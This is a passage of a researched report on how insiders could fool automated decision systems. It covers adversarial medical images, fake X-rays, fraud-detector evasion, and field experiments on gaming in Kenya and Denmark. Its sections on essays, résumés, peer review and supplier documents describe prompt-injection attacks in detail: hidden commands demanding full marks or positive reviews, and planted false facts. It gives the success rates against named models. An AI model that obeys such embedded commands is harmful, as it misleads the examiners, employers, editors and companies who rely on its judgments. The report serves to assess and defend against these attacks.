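| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
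| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each model chose between two answers, and every computed attack pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing. Under the invisible white-box attack, the models were wrong about every image, with an average confidence of 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images. A payer that sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would have missed these errors.

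The ordinary patches did more damage than their accuracy figures show. In the lung test, accuracy stayed at 92.1%, but the chance that the model would rank a diseased X-ray above a healthy one fell from about 94% to 54%. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the test X-rays were healthy, so a model that called nearly everything healthy would usually be right. The computed patches still had a far greater effect, so the pattern mattered as well as the fact that part of the image was covered.

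The black-box attacks still relied on some knowledge of the target, because the stand-in had the same architecture. An insider may not know which architecture an insurer uses. Chang and colleagues note that clinicians usually have only black-box access, although they can submit images and see the model's answers. The invisible attack also requires the attacker to edit the image file. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could avoid this by fixing a patch to the camera lens, which would alter every photograph, but anyone who looked at the photographs could see the patch.

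### Why medicine seemed exposed

Finlayson and colleagues expected medicine to be an easier target than most fields. Specialists often disagree about what a scan shows, so an attacker who alters only borderline images leaves no obvious error for a reviewer to find. Clinics take images in standard positions and lighting, so an attack doesn't have to work from different angles and in changing light, as a sticker meant to fool a self-driving car does. Most successful medical models adapted one of a few public networks, which made it easier to build a good stand-in for the target model. Hospitals also replace software slowly. By one estimate, giving up the 1978 diagnosis codes mentioned earlier could take a major health centre up to 15 years and cost up to $20 million.

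Without a clear right answer, it is also hard to tell an attack from an honest workaround, such as the one used by the physician with the opioid patient. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that storing image fingerprints would block both attacks and honest workarounds. But honest workarounds are easier to imagine with billing codes and wording than with pixels. A doctor who disagrees with a model can write down her reasons, so she has little honest use for adding invisible noise to an image unless the insurer ignores them.

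In the 2018 preprint's version of the mole-surgery scenario, a dishonest dermatologist adds computed changes to the photographs that the insurer's model checks. If she does this only with doubtful moles, a reviewer who examines the same photographs will struggle to show that the model was wrong. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that she could continue indefinitely. That seems too strong, because thousands of needless operations would make her total unusually high, and an insurer can count operations without looking at any photographs.

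In the preprint's version of the clinical-trial scenario, the regulator's model measures tumours on chest CT scans. The drug company could even publish the altered scans, because they would look normal. The preprint cites an estimate that median revenue from a cancer drug can reach $1.67 billion within four years of approval, so a company could easily afford the technical help. But a trial involves more people than a dermatology practice. If the hospitals that took the scans kept the originals, a regulator could compare a few with the company's files, or ask a radiologist to measure the tumours by hand.

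### Attacks on newer models

Each of the 2018 models could answer only one question. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 medical images. They computed the changes on four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and altered only the background of each scan, outside the area a doctor would examine. This was a harder test than the 2018 black-box attack because CLIP is a different kind of model from the ones they attacked.

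An AI judge scored the attacks, giving credit for diagnoses that were wrong but medically plausible. The attacks scored 0.79 against InternVL, an open model, but about 0.47 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 against MedVLM-R1, a specialised medical model. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lower scores against the last two to their training in step-by-step reasoning. The scores do not measure the share of diagnoses that changed, so they cannot be compared with the 2018 percentages. A separate test on 100 chest X-rays did count wrong classifications, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLLaMA-Vision, another medical model.

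Some of the errors would suit an insider. In one example, the model's finding changed from a possible growth of pigment cells to a malignant melanoma, a mistake that a surgeon paid per operation might want. In another, the finding for a brain scan changed from a possible tumour to normal, which could help an insurer that did not want to cover treatment.

The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. When the researchers reduced this to four, its score against one open model fell from 0.74 to 0.43. They expect the attack to work less well on images with little background, such as microscope slides of tissue. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also used altered chest X-rays to produce false diagnoses from GPT-4.1, so the weakness is not limited to one method.

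An insider may be able to mislead a model without altering the image. *Aloe-Vision* (2026), which introduces a family of medical vision-language models, reports that GPT-5.2's performance dropped significantly when images came with misleading captions. A clinic often writes the text that accompanies a scan, and writing a false sentence takes no technical skill.

Poor image quality can also cause errors. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested models on 40 kinds of image disturbance, none designed to produce a particular wrong answer. When the models answered questions about the images, Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance fell by 54%, while the medical models lost less than 20%. An insider could keep submitting poor images until the model gave the answer they wanted, then blame the error on the camera, although they could not control which diagnosis each image produced.

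Defences have improved too. Training on altered images made the *Aloe-Vision* models harder to mislead, and it had a similar effect on a CT model in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026). *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a check that detects attacks by how the model's prediction changes when the image is disturbed. It reports unusually high detection rates for white-box attacks and concludes that attackers cannot adapt to the check. That conclusion calls for caution, because Finlayson and colleagues were already citing an analysis in 2018 that had quickly broken a series of promising defences.

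Since 2018, attacks have begun to work on models whose makers keep the design secret, but less completely than they did on the three ResNet models. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, and the scores may not apply to them.

### Whether radiologists notice

Fraud that relies on invisible noise can fail if a doctor looks at the image, because it still shows a healthy mole or lung and the doctor may overrule the model. Altering the visible anatomy may mislead both the doctor and the model.

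Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested attacks on a diagnostic model using altered mammograms. They trained image generators to add signs of cancer to healthy images and remove them from diseased ones. The model misclassified the altered images in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Adding signs of cancer, the change that would justify extra treatment, was less reliable than removing them. It worked in 209 of 319 cases, compared with 42 of 44 for removal.

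Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast-imaging radiologists to pick out the altered mammograms, and the radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of them. In a session of only real mammograms, two radiologists accepted about 90% as real, but another accepted only 60%. Training them on 100 pairs of real and altered images made two of the five worse at recognising real ones.

In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists diagnosed 80 lung scans without knowing that some had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans to which the researchers had added it, and found none in 94% of those from which the researchers had removed it. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition was wrong about all the altered scans. The paper mainly describes a hacker inside a hospital's network, but a clinic that sends its own scans to an insurer could alter them without breaking into anything.

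Both teams had to train special networks to make their forgeries. General-purpose image generators have since made this much easier. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Some of the fakes came from ChatGPT. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that only seven of the 17 noticed the ChatGPT images before the researchers revealed the study's purpose. Once they knew the purpose, the radiologists told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Four AI models given the same task scored between 57% and 85%.

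In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two commercial image generators to make fake X-rays showing four chest conditions. Four radiologists detected 56.1% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% when the generators also received a real, healthy X-ray to work from.

Overall, the radiologists detected 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real images. At these rates, most of the images flagged by an insurer that receives few fakes would be real. If ten in every 1,000 images were fake, its reviewers would flag about 80, of which only four or five would be fake and the rest would come from honest practices.

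### Cheaper routes to the same payment

A fraudster could avoid the effort of making an adversarial image by sending a photograph of another patient's mole. Finlayson and colleagues reply that images of the retina, chest and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and search its files for the same image under another name. An adversarial image would pass both checks because it shows the right patient.

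The reply is reasonable, but Finlayson and colleagues did not test it. The first check needs an earlier image of the same patient, which an insurer may not have. The second can't detect a borrowed image that nobody has submitted before. A claim for a new patient that used such an image would therefore pass both checks.

A brief search of news reports and prosecutors' announcements found no confirmed case of anyone using adversarial noise to defraud a health insurer. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a successful attack would leave only a normal-looking image and a paid claim. Confirmed frauds involving medical images used much simpler methods.

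One of them fits the preprint's reply well. Thomas O'Lear ran a portable X-ray company in Ohio and billed public health programmes for thousands of services it had not provided, including about 151 on dates after the patients had died. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2022), he responded to an audit by forging records and passing off the same X-ray image as belonging to different patients. A search for duplicates would have caught that. But he needed the images only to cover up the fraud during the audit, and he collected about $2 million in total.

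The identity checks would not have caught Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 months' imprisonment* (2022) describes how he broke patients' teeth with his drill and sent insurers X-rays of the damage to get them to pay for crowns. The X-rays showed the right patients and real damage, so a perfectly accurate model would have confirmed the damage. The number of crowns he performed was more revealing than the X-rays, since it placed him at or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists from 2016 to 2019.

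A doctor can also exaggerate what an image shows without altering it. Cardiovascular Business reports in *Cardiologist agrees to pay $5M for overstating heart findings* that a North Carolina cardiologist and his practice agreed to pay $5.02 million to settle government claims, including an allegation that he had overstated the narrowing of patients' heart valves to justify risky procedures. No court found the allegations proved. If an insurer relies on the doctor's written findings, its model has no image to check.

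Image generators have given fraudsters another method, which identity checks may not catch. A fraudster could ask a generator to add a disease to the patient's own healthy X-ray, and the fake could keep much of the patient's anatomy. Wang and colleagues started from X-rays of other people of the same sex and similar age, and they did not test whether the results would pass an identity check. A fake made from the patient's own X-ray could also mislead a human reviewer, and the forger would not need to know anything about the insurer's model. For most frauds, that makes it a better tool than adversarial noise. Noise has an advantage in borderline cases because it leaves the image showing what the doctor saw and adds no invented tumour that a later examination could disprove.

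## Laboratory attacks on fraud detectors and document-reading models

An insurance claim often reaches a fraud detector as a row in a table, with a column for each fact, such as the date, the amount, the diagnosis code and the patient's age. Researchers call this tabular data and have adapted attacks on image models to it. They have also attacked language models that read whole documents, including essays, résumés, scientific papers and suppliers' paperwork.

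### How a claim differs from a picture

Slightly changing every pixel of a photograph still leaves a valid photograph, but small changes to a record in a table can make it invalid. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that an applicant cannot edit some fields, such as the total a customer has borrowed in the past, because the lender's own system fills them in. A yes-or-no field cannot hold the value 0.4. Fields also have to be consistent with one another. If a loan form lists mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, changing only one figure makes the total wrong. A record can pass all these checks and still look wrong to a person, for example if someone with no job reports a high income.

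Many published attacks ignore some of these limits. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies. All measured how often the attack fooled the model, and 44 followed at least some of the rules for a valid record. But only 28 kept related fields consistent, only 19 tried the attack on a defended model, only 11 considered whether a person would find the altered record plausible, and only one measured success by the money a bank lost.

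### Changes that still pay

Attacks on images keep each change too small to see, but "small" has no clear meaning in a table. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether changing the device used for a payment from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change. Raising the payment from $200 to $2,000 is plainly a large one, but a thief would be delighted if the detector let it through. They therefore drop the limit on size and ask whether the attack makes a profit. The attacker goes ahead if the altered record fools the model and

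g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where x is the original record, x′ is the altered one, g is what the attacker receives if it gets through, c is the cost of the changes, and τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble.

Suppose a detector flags a false claim for $2,000 (the figures are invented). If a forged invoice costing $300 would get the claim through, the fraudster would make $1,700. Cutting the claim to $250 might also work at no cost, but the fraudster would make only $250. Strategic classification weighs gain against cost in the same way. Kireev and colleagues add that an attacker can account for the risk of getting caught by subtracting the expected loss from the gain.

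The experiment used records of about 600,000 financial transactions. The attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device, each at an estimated price. The attacker could not see inside the models but could submit trial transactions and read the risk score for each. Successful attacks made an average profit of roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model. Attacks on TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, were the most profitable, and nearly every test record could be altered to fool it. A simpler model, logistic regression, resisted far more of the attacks, but it was right only 62% of the time even without an attack.

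An insider would rarely have such good access, because a biller normally learns whether the insurer paid a claim, and perhaps why it refused, but not the claim's fraud score. Kireev and colleagues also assumed that a disguised transaction brings in as much as the original. That is reasonable when a fraudster switches phones, but less so for an insurance claim, where changing a suspicious field may also change the payout.

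One defence is to build the detector without any field that the attacker can change. This lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the transactions. On a set of home-loan applications, where the researchers assumed that applicants could alter 28 of the 33 fields, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not much better than guessing. A medical insurer would have a similar problem, since the practice seeking payment supplies most of the information on the claim. Training the model on examples of attacks reduced accuracy less and worked well when the defender had estimated the attacker's budget correctly, but the attacker still made a high profit when the defender had greatly underestimated it.

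### From the laboratory to a live system

Cartella and colleagues at Sony had earlier shown how much these practical details matter. They used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the rejected ones as frauds. The attacker had the model's training data but did not need to know what kind of model it was. The model used XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

Standard attack software failed on every application because it stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, while this model rejected anything above 0.192. Once the researchers corrected the threshold, three attacks succeeded every time, although 87% of the values one of them produced were impossible. The researchers then allowed only realistic values, locked four fields, including age and credit history, and steered the changes away from ten fields they thought a human investigator would check. The attacks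 still succeeded every time. In one case, changing only the recorded status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

Cartella and colleagues also tried the method on a real fraud detector then in use. They used a stand-in model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the detector. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals but accepted only six of the 44 (13.6%). At that rate, a fraudster would lose money unless each success earned more than six times what each failure cost. Cartella and colleagues kept the details of the system secret, so outsiders cannot tell what the six transactions would have been worth. Still, a test on a working system is better evidence of what an insider could achieve than a perfect score on a public dataset.

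### A 99% success rate

Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, trained a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into artificial records, and rewarded it when a fraud detector accepted those records as legitimate. The attack used the detector's outputs but required no knowledge of how it worked or what data it was trained on. It succeeded 99% of the time against both detectors they attacked.

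The claims seem to be for motor insurance, although the paper's title suggests medical claims. The fields that most influenced the detectors included the severity of the incident, the amount claimed for a vehicle and the policyholder's hobbies. The dataset had 1,000 claims, and only a fifth of them were available for testing.

The detectors were also easy targets. One was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, with an F1 score of 0.419, which by the paper's formula means nearly three mistakes for every fraud it caught. The other, an XGBoost model, was 82.5% accurate, but even a cruder attack that added random noise and kept any change that worked cut its accuracy to 7%. The new method cut it to 1%.

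It is unclear whether the attack would earn any money. Pang and Li write of subtly modifying real claims, but their generator started from random numbers, and they did not check whether its records described a possible accident or would lead to a payment. The easiest way to make a claim look honest may be to ask for less. A fraudster who gets past the detector by turning a $20,000 write-off into a $900 scrape loses most of the money. The 99% figure therefore shows that records acceptable to these detectors are easy to find, but a fraudster has the harder task of getting a particular false claim accepted at close to its full value.

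### Accounting entries

Companies record each transaction as a journal entry, and auditors use software to search for unusual entries. In *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to learn the patterns in journal entries and generate new ones. They showed how someone could use the network to disguise a fraudulent entry so that the audit software would miss it.

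The attacker needs many past entries to learn from. An outsider would struggle to get these, but a company under audit has its whole ledger and also writes the new entries. However, an entry is only one record of a payment. If the money went to an employee's cousin, the bank statement still shows where it went, however ordinary the entry looks. A random check of entries against bank records could still catch the fraud.

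### Commands in essays and résumés

Language models are open to prompt injection, unlike fraud detectors that work on tables. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how the models are built, which gives them no reliable way to separate instructions from data.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested prompt injection on a random sample of 100 essays that ninth-grade pupils in Estonia had written for a national trial exam. They added the same sentence to each essay, ordering the grader to give full marks. A pupil could have done this without knowing anything about the grading model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the essays with and without the sentence.

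The sentence raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least two points, and the largest gain was 16. GPT-4.1 gave ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average without the command, so the average gain was roughly 70% of the points still available. Karjus and colleagues do not present this as a systematic study. They used one model and one command, and did not warn the grader about commands in the essays. The result fairly illustrates what could happen to an exam board that took no precautions, but it does not show how well simple precautions would work.

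*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked pools of ten invented candidates competing for an IT support job. Some résumés contained an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. The applicant controlled only their own résumé.

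When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one added a sentence, that candidate rose by about four places under DeepSeek, whether the sentence was praise or a command. That is close to the maximum, since a candidate who starts at a random place among ten can rise by only 4.5 places on average. Under GPT-4o-mini, praise raised the candidate by only 0.6 places and a command by 2.4.

The researchers then gave half the candidates ten years of experience and the other half five. Less experienced candidates who used the command rose by an average of 6.5 places under DeepSeek and 2.6 under GPT-4o-mini. Under DeepSeek, this moved some of them ahead of candidates with ten years of experience.

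The benefit of adding a sentence shrank as more candidates did it. Among equally qualified applicants, it was close to zero under DeepSeek once about eight of the ten had added one, partly because ten people cannot all move up a list of ten. Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening is most vulnerable when manipulation is rare. This may not hold for insurance claims, which do not compete for places as applicants do. A trick that works for one biller may work just as well when many billers use it.

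### Hidden commands in scientific papers

Researchers have run many such experiments on peer review, in which experts assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. They have plenty of material because the machine-learning conference ICLR publishes even its rejected submissions. Some authors have already hidden commands to AI reviewers in real papers, as a later section describes.

Collu and colleagues took one of these real commands, which demanded a positive review with no criticism, and hid it in two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each version five times. The average rating of one paper rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of ten, and the other stayed at 8. The scores were already high, so the command had little room to raise them. The model still listed weaknesses in both papers.

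The researchers then wrote their own commands, with added markers to attract the model's attention, and tested them on 26 rejected papers. The commands generally worked against OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Success against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 depended heavily on using the right markers for each model. An author who did not know which model the reviewer used could improve the odds by including several versions of the command.

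In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 100 ICLR submissions and five models. They copied several hidden texts from real papers. They also had an AI model improve a text over up to three rounds, using the reactions of a practice reviewer. The practice reviewer was normally the model under attack, which gave the attacker an advantage, but the improved texts also worked on other models. The table gives average ratings out of ten.

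| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Short command | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 | 7.58 | 8.45 |
| Longer command | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 | 7.84 | 9.61 |
| Outline of a favourable review | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 | 7.19 | 9.05 |
| Text improved by AI | 9.84 | 10.00 | 6.99 | 8.83 | 9.95 |

The short command barely changed the ratings from Gemini or GPT-5 but added 2.38 points with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The failure that Collu and colleagues saw with GPT-4o therefore does not extend to every model. The longer command raised DeepSeek's rating by at least two points for 96% of the papers.

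GPT-5 was the most resistant. Its rating never went above 7, and the improved text did no better than an outline copied from a real paper. The attack that succeeded against DeepSeek might stop being useful if many authors tried it, since a reviewer that gives nearly every paper full marks is of no use to an editor.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the AI reviewers to look for hidden commands. This greatly reduced the commands' effect, but part of it returned when the researchers told the attacking model to avoid detection. All these attacks relied on software that extracts a file's text, including words that a human reader cannot see.

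### Rewriting without a command

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding a prompt in the paper. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), Yang, Sha and colleagues had an AI system revise papers repeatedly in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The system could change the presentation but not the methods, data or results. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that the method succeeded 75.1% of the time across three reviewer models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten.

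In one example, an AI reviewer criticised a paper for testing its idea on only two datasets. The revised paper still had two datasets but called them "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then repeated that phrase as a strength of the paper and softened its criticism. The revision had fixed none of the six weaknesses in the original review, but the reviewer dropped three of them and described the other three more mildly.

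A single rewrite has a smaller effect. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 ICLR papers once each under several sets of instructions, without seeing any reviews. The same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the papers, and scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Style accounts for only part of that increase, because some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support, and one set of instructions told the rewriting model to try to manipulate the reviewer.

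*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) criticises much of this research for looking mainly for revisions that raise scores, which draws attention to the most favourable cases. That criticism applies more to the 1.21-point gain, which came from repeated attempts guided by feedback. The 0.45-point gain is probably a better estimate of what an author could gain from one attempt.

A higher score does not prove that anyone was misled, since a clearer paper may deserve a better review. But another experiment, by Dycke and Gurevych, gives reason to doubt that AI reviewers were rewarding better science. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers damaged the reasoning in some versions of 133 papers and made only superficial edits to others. Damaging the reasoning made no statistically significant difference to the AI reviewers' scores compared with the superficial edits. Wang and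 colleagues also caution that there is little evidence so far of manipulation changing a conference's decisions.

In a related test in the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam after receiving a summary of the marking criteria. When the same model graded them under strict instructions, 19 received the full 27 points, while pupils' essays averaged 18.2. GPT-4.1 got these nearly perfect marks by writing to the criteria, without any hidden command, though it may have favoured its own style, and human examiners did not mark the essays.

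Medical billing offers a similar opportunity, because a drafting model can write every note to fit CMS's published criteria. None of these experiments used clinical notes, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The risk is greatest where the wording affects the payment, as with a doctor's choice between "stable" and "getting worse". A payer could check whether its model scores two truthful descriptions of the same visit differently.

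### False facts in compliance documents

Companies also use language models to turn suppliers' documents into standard records, such as safety summaries, customs declarations and bid comparisons. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports attacks on five models performing six such tasks. The attacks added text to the documents. Some of this text told the model to ignore its instructions or leave something out, and some gave it false information to replace the facts.

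Of 3,000 attempted attacks, 65.1% succeeded, but this figure combines two kinds of access. In half of the attempts, the attacker added text to the end of the model's instructions, which a supplier normally could not do, and 73.2% succeeded. In the other half, the text was inside the document, where a supplier could put it, and 57.0% succeeded.

The success rate of the attacks depended most on the choice of model. Attacks succeeded between 84% and 90% of the time against three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a version of Claude Sonnet. In one test, a supplier's document contained an instruction to record a quoted price of $0.01. Claude reported the suspicious instruction and used the real price of $11,040. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results probably exaggerate the risk to a company using the best models available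 at the end of 2026.

False information was the most effective attack in every task. It succeeded in all attempts against GPT-4o and 45% of those against Claude, which never obeyed a command to ignore its instructions. Watson and colleagues suggest that false information is harder to recognise as an attack than a command to disregard the rules, because it looks like an ordinary correction.

The exact rates may not be reliable because the documents were artificial and a program counted an attack as successful if certain telltale words appeared in the output. A model that quoted those words in a warning could have been scored as fooled. In one case, Claude noticed an attempt to extract a confidential reference number but printed the number in its warning, which was a real leak.

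Watson and colleagues recommend checking important facts against more than one source. That would also catch a false figure that a supplier typed into the specification. No defence against prompt injection would catch it, because the model would be copying the figure correctly.

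## Field experiments on gaming, tax audits and inspections

In the laboratory studies, researchers acted as cheats. They had technical skill and nothing to lose, so their results show what a determined insider could do. Field experiments in Kenya, Denmark and India show what people did when their own money or penalties were at stake. Each experiment randomly assigned people or firms to different rules or checks, so on average the groups should have differed only in those rules or checks. None of the experiments involved an insurer or a language model.

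### Paying Kenyans for looking rich

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that decide whether to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of adults had such a loan at the time of the experiment, and some borrowers had learned what behaviour the apps reward. According to a news report, one man used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

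*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that tested strategic classification. Their later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), analyses more weeks of data and revises the results. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people based on its predictions about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts sent, but not what anyone said or wrote. A survey collected each person's income and other traits.

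In some weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones, so the data showed their normal use. The researchers trained an ordinary model on these data with LASSO, a standard method that keeps the most useful features and drops the rest. They limited the model to three features so that participants could understand the rule. It predicted a higher income for people who made more calls, received more texts and sent fewer texts.

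To build a rule that would withstand gaming, the researchers also had to know how far each behaviour would shift once it paid. In other weeks they offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each evening text (a shilling was worth about one US cent). Their model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, so that a few extra calls are easy and fifty are a nuisance. A person who would naturally make x calls, and who gains β for each one, then makes

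x′ = x + β/c,

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The researchers set β and observed the calls with and without the reward, so they could estimate c. It came to about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of one cent per unit would therefore produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and the variation in texts from day to day was much harder still.

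People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so an unusual number of texts could reflect either a person's income or a talent for gaming. If everyone could game equally well, gaming would do little harm to predictions, because the model could subtract 29 texts from every total. The robust rule uses the weights that should give the smallest error after people have responded. In the income rule, this approach cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 cents to 0.107 and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate. The reward for each outgoing call fell only from 0.625 cents to 0.542.

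### What disclosure cost

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if, for example, the app predicted that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them the ordinary or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. People who saw the rule received the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed how much they would earn by behaving differently.

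People who knew only the goal were poor at gaming the rule. Across all the traits the app tried to guess, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded. When people had the formula, 75.4% did, although most of these estimates were individually too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the person's true trait. The measure, root mean squared error, gives extra weight to large mistakes.

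| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the secret ordinary rule's, so building in the costs removed more than half of the increase. The gap between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For the income guess alone, the improvement was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

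Errors were still smallest when the rule was secret, which is some evidence against the theoretical argument that hiding a rule can backfire. But unlike a billing company, these participants had only a few weeks and no easy way to work out a hidden rule.

The results also test the assumption that people respond as well as they possibly can. Based on its cost estimates, the model predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. The model correctly predicted which rule would do better but overestimated the ordinary rule's error, perhaps because participants only partly exploited that rule.

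Even without gaming, phone use predicted people's traits poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error in the table does not come from manipulation. The choice of traits may also make the robust rule look better than it is. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they favoured traits for which the two rules differed enough to compare, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that these traits may be more sensitive to manipulation than a random selection. They also discarded a week of data after a server failure.

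The experiment shows little about whether people would act dishonestly. Participants who made extra calls told no lies and broke no rule, since the app had invited everyone to try. No one faced an audit or a penalty. A biller who would play such a game might still refuse to invent a diagnosis.

Few payers could run an experiment like this on their own billers, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to estimate the costs. They asked 171 people, including specialists and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs, well below the 0.75 in the 2020 version. Even so, in simulations where the rule was disclosed, basing it on the guesses made income predictions substantially more accurate and left intelligence predictions about the same.

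Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the usual industry practice of retraining an ordinary model whenever people adapt to it. After about four rounds, the model did nearly as well as the robust rule, but further retraining made it worse, because each new model was built on the assumption that people would keep behaving as they had under the last one.

### Danish taxpayers and the employer's copy

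In Kenya, people produced the data that the app evaluated, but much of the information on a Danish tax return comes from someone else. Employers, for instance, report wages to the tax authority, so a worker can't change the authority's figure by leaving it off the return. The authority learns of other income, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings, mainly from the taxpayer.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of Danish taxpayers (42,784 people, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits measured how much people had hidden, and comparing the groups showed how an audit, or the threat of one, changed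 the next return.

People hid almost none of the income that third parties reported, but a substantial share of the income they had to report themselves. Total evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. As a hypothetical example, if third parties reported 95% of all income and people hid none of that but 40% of the rest, only 2% of all income would be hidden.

Both a past audit and a threatening letter led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but neither affected the income that third parties reported. This fits the audit arithmetic in the game theory section. A worker who understates a wage that the employer has already reported is almost certain to be caught, so a letter can hardly raise the risk. The plumber's risk of detection starts low, so a credible threat raises it sharply. The letters announced high chances of an audit, and they would probably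 soon stop working if an authority sent them to everyone without doing the audits.

NBER attributes low evasion in advanced economies more to this supply of information than to moral reluctance to cheat. The letters support that reading, because a threat of detection would not have changed the returns of people who were already declaring everything. The gap between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence about morals, because employees and the self-employed were not randomly assigned and may differ in other ways. Audits also miss some hidden income, particularly unrecorded cash, so the true gap is probably wider than the audits showed.

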